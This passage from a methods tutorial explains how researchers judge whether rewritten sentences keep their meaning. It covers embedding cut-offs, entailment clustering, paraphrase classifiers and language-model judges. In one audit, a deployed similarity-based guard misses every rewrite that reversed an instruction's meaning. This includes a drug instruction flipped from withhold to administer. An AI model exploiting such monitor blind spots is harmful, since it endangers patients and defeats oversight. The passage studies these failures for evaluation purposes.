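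According to the model card, Hugging Face's *E5-large*, the scores cluster between 0.7 and 1.0 because the developers trained with a temperature of 0.01. One developer notes in the discussion *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity* on Hugging Face that the common default is 0.05. In the loss above, a partner that scores 0.1 higher than a wrong answer gets about 7 times its weight at a temperature of 0.05, but about 22,000 times at 0.01. The encoder can therefore separate right from wrong answers without spreading the scores widely. The model card advises users to rely on the order of the scores, not their absolute values.

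Morris and colleagues set the cut-off using human ratings, which calibrates it for one encoder and one kind of edit. Calibration can't correct an encoder that ranks sentences in the wrong order. If a negation scores 0.94 for similarity to the original sentence and a paraphrase scores 0.82, any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the negation.

Bogdan and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.8, the median similarity across all pairs of an original sentence and a replacement the model wrote for it. Using the median leaves plenty of replacements to analyze. It also selects the same pairs if another encoder produces scores in a narrower range but in the same order, whereas a fixed cut-off of 0.8 would not.

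The drawback is that half of all pairs fall below the median by definition, apart from ties, so the rule labels half of them "different" regardless of what they mean. Suppose an encoder ranks pairs perfectly, placing every pair that differs in meaning below every pair that is only reworded. The table shows the results for two invented datasets of 100 pairs.

| | Mostly rewordings | Mostly real differences |
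|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 90 | 10 |
| Real differences | 10 | 90 |
| Labeled "different" | 10 real differences and 40 rewordings | 50 real differences |
| Labeled "same" | 50 rewordings | 10 rewordings and 40 real differences |

The rule makes 40 mistakes in each dataset, even though the ranking is perfect, because it is right only when half the replacements differ in meaning. That share depends on the model, the problems and how randomly the model samples its words. A model that repeats itself more would produce more copies, but the rule would still classify half of all the replacements as different.

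A pair's label also depends on the rest of the dataset. A pair that scores 0.82 is "same" when the median is 0.80, but becomes "different" if the researcher adds problems with predictable steps and the median rises to 0.85. If another researcher reuses 0.8 instead of recomputing the median, the cut-off becomes a fixed default and no longer splits the pairs in half.

The even split holds only for the dataset as a whole. Bogdan and colleagues found that planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty had more "different" replacements than calculations did. Some of this gap is probably real, since the model has less freedom when it writes out a calculation. But the encoder may also contribute, if it gives high similarity scores to calculations that differ only in a number.

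They also counted a sentence's content as recurring later in the reasoning if a later sentence had a similarity to it above 0.8. If the encoder gives high similarity to sentences with opposite meanings, "The answer is not 20" could count as a recurrence of "The answer is 20".

### Reversals that score like copies

Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, tested six encoders on sentences from medical research. They negated 13 sentences, for instance changing "Rip1 was reported to interact with rip3" to "Rip1 was reported to not interact with rip3". In another seven, they swapped a word for its antonym, such as "induces" for "inhibits". For comparison, they used 11 pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. One encoder gave the similar pairs an average similarity of 0.71, the negations 0.97 and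 the antonyms 0.98. The other five also scored the negations and antonyms above the similar pairs, though sometimes by less than 0.01. The samples are tiny and the encoders are old, so the result needed confirmation on newer encoders.

Cao tried nine newer configurations on a headline about polar bears. Eight scored the headline's negation as closer to it than a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1, and the ninth gave both 0.95. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which adding "not" to a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars changed the embedding less than adding "very well" did.

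| Original | Rewording | Reversal | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" | "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity": 0.82 | Negation of the original: 0.94 | gte-base-en-v1.5 |
| "Global warming is real" | "There is no doubt that global warming is real": 0.78 | "Global warming is a hoax": 0.81 | MPNet |
| Funding "may be available" | "may very well be available": 0.96 | "may not be available": 0.98 | SONAR |

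These examples are not typical of every pair. Across a larger set of pairs that people had rated above 0.8, Cao's encoders scored the paraphrase above the negation about 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they scored the negation higher about 52% of the time. The encoders therefore score a negated sentence about as high as one that shares most of the original's content but differs in some details.

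Encoders have similar trouble with quantities. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 encoders 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in a number, in this example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the encoders scored the right answer higher only 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The encoder that Bogdan and colleagues used got 50.6% on the main set. Larger encoders did better on some formats, and one reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8. This task is harder than telling two numbers apart, because the encoder also has to reflect which number satisfies the question. The results therefore suggest a weakness but don't show how often an encoder fails to distinguish two numbers.

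Developers can train encoders to separate negations from paraphrases. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, retrained MPNet on pairs that included negations and paraphrases. On a test of sensitivity to different errors, the model's score rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for negation and from 0.07 to 0.24 for antonyms. The training did little for changed numbers, where the score rose only from 0.01 to 0.02.

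Truong and colleagues used a wider range of negations and added hedged sentences. In their version of MPNet, the similarity of "Global warming is real" to the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while its similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85. On a search test where each item requires ranking two documents correctly for two contrasting queries, success rose from 8% to 41%, where chance is 25%. But they trained the encoder to place "I will probably go to school" closer to "I will go to school" than "I will not go to school". This makes sense for detecting negation, but it may make the encoder a poor choice for studying how models express doubt.

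Retraining also lowered search performance. On a standard set of search tasks, the original MPNet scored 43.1, Anschütz and colleagues' version 36.1, and Truong and colleagues' version 35.8. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports a similar loss in its title. The paper also considers edits that attach a modifier to the wrong noun or swap subject and object. An experimenter who uses the encoder only to filter replacements can accept worse search performance, but an encoder retrained on negation may still miss these other changes.

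Cao's alternative leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the positions that best separate paraphrases from negations. On a harder test that combines negation with antonyms, this weighting raised average accuracy from 59% to 75% with 1,000 training examples. A researcher can turn the weights off for other tasks.

### An audit that separates meaning from wording

Most of these comparisons confound meaning with wording, because the negations change one or two words while many of the paraphrases change most of them. In the audit published in August 2026, Frias measured word overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and complete restatements about 0.06.

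Frias varied meaning and word overlap independently to separate their influences, using four variants of each original sentence. The table shows invented variants of "The check confirms the answer of 20."

| | Similar wording (overlap 0.71) | Different wording (overlap 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "The check verifies the answer of 20." | "So 20 was right after all." |
| Opposite meaning | "The check refutes the answer of 20." | "So 20 was wrong after all." |

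Comparing the two rows within a column shows whether the score reflects meaning, and comparing the two columns within a row shows whether it reflects wording. Frias wrote such sets for two tasks: deciding whether two hypotheses are the same, and deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint from the original. Each task had 10 originals and therefore 40 pairs. The audit covered nine encoder configurations, some of them variants of the same encoder.

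The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. Suppose three pairs with the same meaning score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.84, and three with opposite meanings score 0.93, 0.88 and 0.82. The pair with the same meaning scores higher in six of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67.

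Frias first compared sentences that reversed the original's meaning in similar words with sentences that restated it in different words, as a careless evaluation would. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 0.04 in the others. With word overlap held constant, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. In 29 of 36 matched comparisons, a reversal moved the embedding further than a rewording did. The embeddings therefore reflect reversals to some extent, which the first comparison hid.

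The encoders separated differences in wording much more reliably. With meaning held constant, the AUROC for telling similar from different wording was between 0.975 and 1. It was this high partly because the two levels of overlap were far apart. When Frias tested smaller differences in overlap, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

Some encoders did well on the most important contrast, telling a reversal of meaning from a paraphrase that changes equally few words. The two strongest had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 across both tasks. But no single cut-off was best for both similarly and differently worded sentences, because the best cut-offs for the two groups were 0.11 to 0.56 apart.

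Frias then applied five cut-offs from published programs and guidelines to every encoder and task, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of same-meaning pairs accepted and the share of opposite-meaning pairs rejected. It never exceeded 0.700, and its median was 0.525. Accepting every pair gives 0.5.

The audit also covered a working system, a guard meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged a rewrite when its similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and its similarity was 0.96. The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites.

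A cut-off of 0.60 was too low, since every harmful rewrite scored at least 0.83. But raising it would hardly have helped, because even the best cut-off for the test data gave a balanced accuracy below 0.58.

Two other kinds of change were harder to detect than negation. On the two sets of test texts, the AUROC was 0.43 and 0.44 for negations, 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities or units, and 0 and 0.125 for weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". The last two values mean that faithful rewrites almost always scored lower than rewrites that turned a requirement into a recommendation.

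Three repairs also failed on texts from a separate writing session. Switching to the encoder that had done best in the audit gave 0.433, where 0.5 is chance. A rule that combined similarity with word overlap scored 0.750 on the first set of texts but 0.533 on the new one, although Frias had predicted that it would pass. It failed because faithful rewrites overlapped with the originals to different degrees in the two sets. A model that judges entailment fell from 0.831 to 0.533.

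The audit had only 10 pairs per cell, so most of the confidence intervals for individual comparisons include chance. One annotator labeled the pairs, and one language model generated the texts, most of which were short instructions from software or medicine. Frias tested only one deployed system from end to end. The exact figures may not carry over to reasoning traces, but the confusion of meaning with wording should, because it arises from how people write reversals and paraphrases.

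### What the filter removes from an experiment

A similarity filter meant to remove near-copies tends to drop sentences that reverse the meaning with a small edit and keep sentences that say the same thing in different words. In a reasoning trace, the small reversals may be the most informative alternatives. For example, "So the number has 19 bits" and "So the number has 20 bits" have a word overlap of 0.71, but only one is correct, and the filter could discard the second as a copy of the first.

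Suppose the original sentence leads to the right answer in 80% of runs, and the model writes 100 replacements.

| Replacement | Number | Right answers | Correct filter | Similarity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rewording | 20 | 80% | Drop | Drop |
| Thorough rewording | 20 | 80% | Drop | Keep |
| Short reversal | 20 | 20% | Keep | Drop |
| Another step | 40 | 40% | Keep | Keep |

With the correct filter, 33% of the remaining runs reach the right answer, compared with 53% with the similarity filter. The similarity filter therefore lowers the original sentence's apparent contribution from 47 percentage points to 27, and the KL divergence from 0.51 to 0.18. Both filters keep 60 runs, so counting the remaining runs would not reveal the mistake.

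The error can make a sentence look either less or more important. If the short reversals had little effect on the answer and the other steps had a large effect, dropping the reversals could make the original sentence look more important. The researcher can't predict the direction without knowing how each kind of replacement affects the answer.

An experimenter who instead wants to confirm that sentences are paraphrases can set a high similarity cut-off, but this rejects thorough rewordings and may accept reversals of meaning. At the 0.95 cut-off used in *PSF-Med*, both the rewording and the negation of the sentence about Fulbright funding would pass with SONAR embeddings. Dropping doubtful pairs near the cut-off doesn't solve this, because many reversals score close to 1.

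### Checking an encoder at matched word overlap

A researcher can check in advance whether an encoder is good enough for her material. The following procedure adapts the audit to an experiment on reasoning traces.

1. Draw about 40 original sentences from the traces, including calculations, plans and expressions of doubt.
2. Write the four variants of each, without looking at any similarity scores. Vary how the meaning changes, using negations, antonyms, different numbers and weaker or stronger claims. If the experiment has a target attribute, the change should affect that attribute.
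3. Compute the word overlap between each variant and its original. Rewrite variants until the same-meaning and opposite-meaning versions have nearly equal overlap within each column.
4. Ask people who don't know the intended labels whether each variant keeps the meaning, and replace the ones they dispute.
5. Embed everything and compute the AUROC for meaning separately for similar and different wording.
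6. Apply the planned cut-off and count the errors in each of the four cells.
7. Repeat the check on sentences that someone else has written, without changing the cut-off.

Using more originals makes the AUROC estimate more precise. If the true AUROC is 0.8, an estimate from 10 pairs of each kind has a margin of error of about 0.2, so it can hardly rule out chance. With 40 pairs of each kind, the margin is about 0.1.

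*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) offers a quicker first test, which compares the effect of inserting a negation with that of inserting a harmless word. For example, "The answer is not 20" and "The answer is indeed 20" have the same word overlap with "The answer is 20". Some encoders in that study failed to distinguish the two kinds of insertion. An encoder that fails this test is unsuitable, but one that passes may still miss changed numbers or antonyms.

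The AUROC and the error counts can lead to different conclusions about an encoder. In the invented example with an AUROC of 0.67, all six pairs score above 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.8 labels them all "same". If the AUROC is high in both columns but the errors are concentrated in two of the cells, the encoder separates the meanings and the errors come from using a single cut-off. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, no cut-off will help. The researcher can then use similarity to find exact or nearly exact copies, and send any pair that differs in a number, a negation or a word such as "must" to another judge.

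## Using entailment models, paraphrase classifiers and language-model judges

An encoder embeds each sentence separately. Other judges process both sentences together, so a changed number or an added "not" can directly affect the verdict. An entailment model labels whether one sentence follows from the other. A paraphrase classifier labels the pair as the same or different in meaning. A general language model answers whatever question the researcher writes. These judges are slower than embeddings and also need checking. The entailment model that Frias tried as a fix did well on one set of texts but performed almost at chance on the next.

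### Clustering by entailment in both directions

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to measure how uncertain a language model is about a question. They sampled several answers and grouped those with the same meaning, so that different wordings of one answer would not look like uncertainty. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster.
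3. For each comparison, run an entailment model once in each direction. It returns "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".
4. If both runs return "entailment", add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one.

Suppose the question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and the entailment model makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
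| A: "19." | None | Starts cluster 1 |
| B: "It has 20 binary digits." | Contradicts A | Starts cluster 2 |
| C: "It has 19 binary digits." | A and C entail each other | Joins cluster 1 |
| D: "It has 20 binary digits, because each of its five digits takes four bits." | Contradicts A; entails B, but B does not entail D | Starts cluster 3 |

This takes four comparisons, or eight runs of the model, instead of the six comparisons needed to check every pair. The saving grows with the number of answers, as long as they fall into few clusters.

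Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are over the clusters:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of cluster *c*, which the researcher can estimate as the share of answers in it. The shares above are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the semantic entropy is 1.04. Treating all four answers as different would give 1.39, and putting D with B would give 0.69. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect answers. An experimenter who replaces sentences can use the clusters directly, for instance by counting how many replacements fall into the original sentence's cluster.

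Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment test by hand on 300 samples from each of two question sets. It was right 92.7% of the time on one and about 95% on the other. When they sampled answers with much more randomness, its accuracy fell to 61%, because many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the source passage. Raising the randomness to get more varied replacements may therefore make the judge less reliable.

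### Including the context without using it as evidence

On its own, "Paris." makes no claim, so it does not entail "The capital of France is Paris." It does entail that sentence when it is given as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues therefore add the question to the start of each answer before testing entailment. For a sentence in a reasoning trace, the context is the problem and all the earlier sentences, which also show what words like "it" and "this" refer to.

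A long context can also make sentences with different meanings seem equivalent. Suppose a trace has already established that 66666 has five digits and that each takes four bits. One replacement repeats the first fact and another repeats the second. They make different claims, but the context plus either one entails the other, so they would pass a strict test for equivalence. The judge should use the context to interpret the sentences, then compare only what they claim themselves. A language-model judge can follow an instruction to do this. For an entailment model, the experimenter can rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the number 66666", and leave out the context.

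### Why the order of comparison can matter

If sentence A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. This property, transitivity, is why the procedure compares a new answer with only one member of each cluster. Real judges violate it because they accept pairs that are only nearly equivalent, and small differences add up.

A judge might match "The result is 20" with "The result should be 20", and "The result should be 20" with "The result might be 20", but not "The result is 20" with "The result might be 20". The clusters then depend on which sentence comes first.

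| Order | Clusters |
|---|---|
| is, should be, might be | {is, should be} and {might be} |
| should be, is, might be | {should be, is, might be} |
| might be, should be, is | {might be, should be} and {is} |

If the original sentence is "The result is 20", then "The result should be 20" counts as a copy under the first two orders and as a real alternative under the third. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order might affect their clusters, but they found no noticeable problem when they inspected the results.

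Other implementations resolve such conflicts differently. The pseudocode in *Propaganda AI* (2025) doesn't check whether an answer already belongs to a cluster, so an answer can move from an earlier cluster to a later one. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, compare all pairs, link those that entail each other, and put all sentences connected by a chain of links in one cluster. The clusters then don't depend on the order of comparison, but a chain of small changes can join sentences that differ considerably, such as one with "is" and one with "might be".

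Liao and colleagues tested whether this chaining affected their audit of six models that describe images. The audit flags a model when its answers are unusually uniform and differ from those of the other models. With a stricter rule for clusters, it flagged 138 cases instead of 142, and 18 of the 20 highest-scoring cases stayed the same. Chaining therefore had little effect on the audit, but it could matter more in a study of doubt, where many sentences differ only slightly in strength.

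An experimenter who only needs to remove copies of the original can avoid the problem by comparing each replacement with the original. Clusters are necessary only when the replacements have to be grouped with one another.

### One-way entailment and the other kinds of difference

Answer D in the worked run gives the same number as B but adds a reason. Someone counting final answers would put D in B's cluster, while someone studying the effect of explanations would not. Two-way entailment always separates them, and models often use it to separate answers even when no reader would consider the difference important.

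*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. Sentence encoders had the opposite problem, with an average similarity of 0.91 when the researchers changed only the key fact in an answer.

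They trained an encoder that processes the question together with each answer, placing correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones further away. Replacing the usual judges with this encoder improved uncertainty estimates in 120 of 126 comparisons, and it needs only one run per answer. But the training treats all correct answers to a question as having the same meaning, which is wrong for questions like "Name a continent". It also teaches the encoder to ignore hedges and explanations in correct answers. The encoder therefore suits experiments on factual answers but not on how a model expresses doubt.

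"Not equivalent" covers several relations, so an experimenter should record which one holds. The table shows replacements for "The witness was certain that the car was red."

| Relation to the original | Replacement | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The witness was unsure whether the car was red." | The effect of certainty as opposed to doubt |
| The replacement entails the original | "The witness was certain that the car was a red Toyota." | The effect of adding the make |
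| The original entails the replacement | "The witness was certain about the color of the car." | The effect of leaving out which color it was |
| Neither entails the other, but both fit the text | "The witness lived near the crossing." | The effect of this sentence compared with another the writer might have used |
| Unrelated | "The area of a circle is π times the radius squared." | Mostly the effect of an interruption |

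Contradictions are suited to testing whether a claim influences the outcome, and one-way entailments to testing the effect of a single detail. To measure how much a step in a reasoning trace matters, the experimenter needs other steps the model might plausibly have taken, most of which will neither entail nor contradict the original.

An entailment model labels both the sentence about the crossing and the one about circles "neutral". The experimenter needs another measure to separate them, for example the probability that the model being studied would write each sentence at that point. Entailment is also a poor fit for sentences such as "Let me convert the number to decimal", which are neither true nor false. For those, it is better to ask whether the original and its replacement start the same next step.

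Some methods keep the distinctions between entailment, neutral and contradiction instead of reducing them to "same" or "different". *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, Kernel Language Entropy. It scores each direction as 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, then adds the two scores. Equivalent sentences get 2, one-way entailments 1.5, neutral pairs 1 and mutual contradictions 0. The sum suits a measure of uncertainty, but an experimenter looking for contradictions needs the separate labels, because a sum of 1 could also come from entailment in one direction and contradiction in the other.

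### Paraphrase classifiers and shared words

A paraphrase classifier is trained on sentence pairs that people have labeled as paraphrases or not. It needs one run per pair, but it doesn't show which sentence is more specific. It also learns the annotators' standard for what counts as a paraphrase. Kovatchev's annotators labeled many one-way entailments as paraphrases, so a classifier trained on such labels may do the same.

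In most collections of sentence pairs, paraphrases share more words than other pairs do, so a classifier can score well by measuring word overlap. Zhang, Baldridge and He exposed this weakness in 2019 with a dataset called PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). They swapped words to produce pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but describe different journeys. They also translated sentences into another language and back, which often yields true paraphrases with high overlap. People then judged whether the sentences were fluent and whether each pair had the same meaning.

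The PAWS dataset contains 108,463 sentence pairs. The best classifiers of the time, trained on existing data, were right on less than 40% of them, worse than random guessing. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised accuracy to 85% without harming performance on the older tasks. Simpler models that couldn't represent relations between distant words failed even with this training.

The low scores therefore came largely from the training data, and better examples corrected much of the problem. But a classifier trained on swapped words may still miss a changed number or a change from "must" to "should". Before using a classifier to check patient vignettes, a researcher should test it on pairs with the kinds of change her rewriting method produces.

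### Writing the prompt for a language-model judge

A language-model judge needs no training data because the researcher can describe the relation she wants. The description matters as much as the choice of model. Liao and colleagues tell their judge to ignore differences in detail and check whether one answer's "core claim" covers the other's, which would probably merge answers B and D. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter prompt for rewordings of test questions. The rewording must not add or remove constraints or change the sentiment, and both questions must have the same assumptions and allow the same answer.

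Neither prompt would suit every experiment, since a word such as "probably" matters in a study of doubt but not in one of arithmetic. The prompt should therefore specify:

- the text that comes before the sentence, and that the judge should use it only for interpretation
- whether the sentences must be interchangeable or one may add detail
- which differences count, such as numbers, negation, degree of certainty, obligation or tone
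- the target attribute, in a question separate from the one about everything else
- the permitted answers, including what to do when the judge can't decide

The program that reads the answers can also introduce mistakes. In the pseudocode of *Propaganda AI*, a reply counts as entailment if it contains the word "entailment", so "This is not an entailment" would count. Faghih and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a reply of exactly "YES" or "NO".

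The researchers also combine several judges. GPT-4.1-mini writes the rewordings, and the researchers discard those that share more than 80% of their words with the original. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini then judge equivalence. Finally, an entailment model must give a score above 0.75 in each direction. If two judges each wrongly accept 5% of pairs that differ in meaning, both will accept only 0.25% of those pairs if their mistakes are independent, but still 5% if they make the same mistakes. Requiring agreement also means rejecting more good paraphrases. If each judge wrongly rejects 5%, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

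### Validating a judge

Recent studies report very different levels of agreement between language-model judges and people. Faghih and colleagues had five annotators check 1,072 pairs of questions, which they describe as already accepted by their judging procedure. The annotators agreed with the procedure on 96.9% of pairs from a set of short factual questions, 98.0% from a set about common misconceptions and 97.7% from a set of school mathematics problems. These figures show that few of the accepted rewordings were bad, but they don't measure how many good ones the procedure rejected.

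Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, gave their judge a harder task. A vision model answered the same question about an image five times, and the judge scored how consistent the answers were by grouping those with the same meaning. For 100 sets of five answers, the researchers compared the judge's scores with scores that two annotators had agreed on through discussion. The scores were identical for 66.0% of the sets and within one point for 91.0%.

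They also report a weighted kappa of 0.79. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance, and this version penalizes large errors more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of lists that the judge scored *i* and the annotators scored *j*. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. An error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

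The 66% score for five answers combines several judgments, so it can't be compared directly with the 97% in the other study. If the judge compares one answer with each of the other four, and each comparison independently has a 90% chance of being right, all four will be right about 66% of the time.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between judges shows that they are right. Five language models and three people rated 1,182 answers in Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

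| Quality rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality, which has checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement between people. On task quality, the figure was 88%. The models therefore seem to share standards that people don't apply. Mukherjee and colleagues studied ratings of quality, so these percentages don't apply to judgments of sameness. But the result is a good reason not to treat a second model's agreement as validation, especially for subjective differences such as tone.

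They also show how an unequal comparison can make a judge look better than it is. When they correlate each model's ratings with the average of three people's ratings instead of with one person's at a time, the correlation for task quality rises from 0.418 to 0.519. That exceeds the correlation of 0.474 between two people, but only because an average contains less random error than one person's rating. A fair test compares both the model and a held-out person with the same reference.

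These studies differ in the task, the statistic and the human reference, so we can't rank the judges by their figures. Even the same judge can perform very differently on another mix of pairs. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of true paraphrases and wrongly accepts 5% of pairs that differ in meaning.

| Among 1,000 candidate pairs | 800 true paraphrases | 200 true paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| True paraphrases accepted | 760 | 190 |
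| Different pairs accepted | 10 | 40 |
| Share of accepted pairs that are wrong | 1.3% | 17.4% |

The judge is 95% accurate in both columns, but in the second column one in six control paraphrases would change the meaning. A researcher should therefore estimate the two error rates separately on her own material, and include pairs that the judge rejected. The sample also needs difficult cases, such as small reversals and heavy rewordings, because Kaliutau's judges missed changes more often when the surrounding prose had changed too. At least two people should rate each pair, so that she can compare how often the judge disagrees with them to how often they disagree with each other. She should write the prompt before looking at the final sample.

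Small samples can rule out only high error rates. If people find no mistakes among *n* randomly chosen accepted pairs, the true share of mistakes is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This limit is about 10% for 30 pairs and 1% for 300.

### Comparing automatic clusters with a person's

McCabe and colleagues tested whole clusterings against human judgment. GPT-4-turbo generated questions meant to have several acceptable answers, and a person removed duplicates and questions with only one acceptable answer. This left 131 questions, such as "Identify a programming language designed by Microsoft", and GPT-4o-mini answered each 100 times. One annotator sorted the answers by meaning, and the researchers compared these clusters with those from entailment judgments and from embeddings. The table covers the questions for which the annotator found more than one meaning.

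| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, with the question | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment model, without the question | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, maximum distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, maximum distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs for which the method and the annotator agree on "same" or "different". It can mislead when there are many meanings. If 100 answers split evenly into ten groups, a method that puts every answer in its own cluster still agrees with the annotator on 91% of pairs. The Fowlkes–Mallows index avoids this by ignoring pairs that both the method and the annotator label "different". Normalized mutual information measures how much knowing one clustering reduces uncertainty about the other. All three measures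 equal 1 when the clusterings are identical.

The entailment model did about as well as the language-model judge, so McCabe and colleagues chose it for its lower cost. The comparison didn't include a version of the entailment model that takes the question as input, so it doesn't show whether context is needed. The answers are also mostly short and similar in form, so leaving out the question may do little harm here.

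Embeddings did nearly as well at a maximum distance of 0.05 but much worse at 0.15, so the result depends heavily on the cut-off. Answers such as "C#" and "TypeScript" are also easier to separate than a sentence and its negation. The comparison supports using embeddings to group short factual answers, but it doesn't address Frias's objection to using them to detect reversals.

### Choosing a judge

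The choice depends on the task and on which mistake would do the most damage.

| Task | Suitable judge | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Group short factual answers | Entailment model in both directions | Splitting answers that differ only in length |
| Find contradictions or added details | Entailment model, keeping the label for each direction | Wrong labels for plans, questions and mathematical steps |
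| Screen many candidate paraphrases cheaply | Paraphrase classifier trained on high-overlap pairs | Accepting one-way entailments and changes absent from its training data |
| Certify control paraphrases | Language-model judge and entailment model, both of which must accept, with people checking a sample | Rejecting thorough rewordings, so that mostly light edits remain |
| Remove copies of a reasoning sentence | Language-model judge that compares each replacement with the original in context | Keeping reworded copies, or dropping short reversals |
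| Check that only the target attribute changed | Language-model judge with separate questions about the attribute and everything else | Overlooking a small change in a heavily rewritten text |

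## Comparing the edit with edits that preserve meaning

Suppose a researcher swaps the patient's gender in a set of vignettes, and a reliable judge confirms that nothing else in the meaning has changed. The model's answer changes in 15% of cases. This alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender, because any small edit might change as many answers. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the tokens as well as the gender they convey, and either change could affect the answer. The researcher also needs to know how often the answers change when she rewords the text but keeps its meaning.

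Yang and colleagues developed a procedure for this comparison and used it to re-examine several published findings of bias.

### Building the comparison

The procedure suits questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no".

1. Make the targeted edit, for example by swapping every gendered word in the vignette.
2. Measure its length, which is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of tokens in the original.
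3. Have another language model paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens. The program tells the model how much it changed and lets it try up to 50 times to come within 0.5 percentage points of the target. If every attempt misses, keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
4. Give all three versions to the model under study and record the probability of each answer.
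5. For each vignette, compute how far the probabilities moved after the targeted edit and after the paraphrase, and subtract the second figure from the first.
6. Test whether the average difference is greater than zero.

Step 3 is necessary because longer paraphrases change more answers. In one text, a 58-token post about arm pain after sneezing, swapping the patient's gender changes one token, so the control also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

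For step 5, Yang and colleagues use the KL divergence and a symmetric version of it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\|M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

*P* and *Q* are the answer probabilities before and after the edit. With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the JSD is about 0.02. The flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes, would miss this shift because "yes" is still the more likely answer. In simulations with effects of known size, the two divergences detected moderate effects far more often than the flip rate.

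Step 6 is a paired t-test. Writing $\Delta_i$ for the difference from step 5 on vignette *i*, and $s_\Delta$ for the standard deviation of these differences over *N* vignettes, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}}$$

Some vignettes are close calls, where almost any edit shifts the answer. Subtracting the paraphrase's effect from the targeted edit's effect on the same vignette removes much of this variation. The flip rate has only one value for the whole dataset, so the researchers resample the vignettes 1,000 times and count how often the targeted edit's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

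They also use two simpler controls. One adds the same irrelevant sentence to every text, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This is easy, but the added sentence doesn't match the length of the targeted edit. The other leaves the prompt unchanged and samples several answers, which shows how much they vary by chance.

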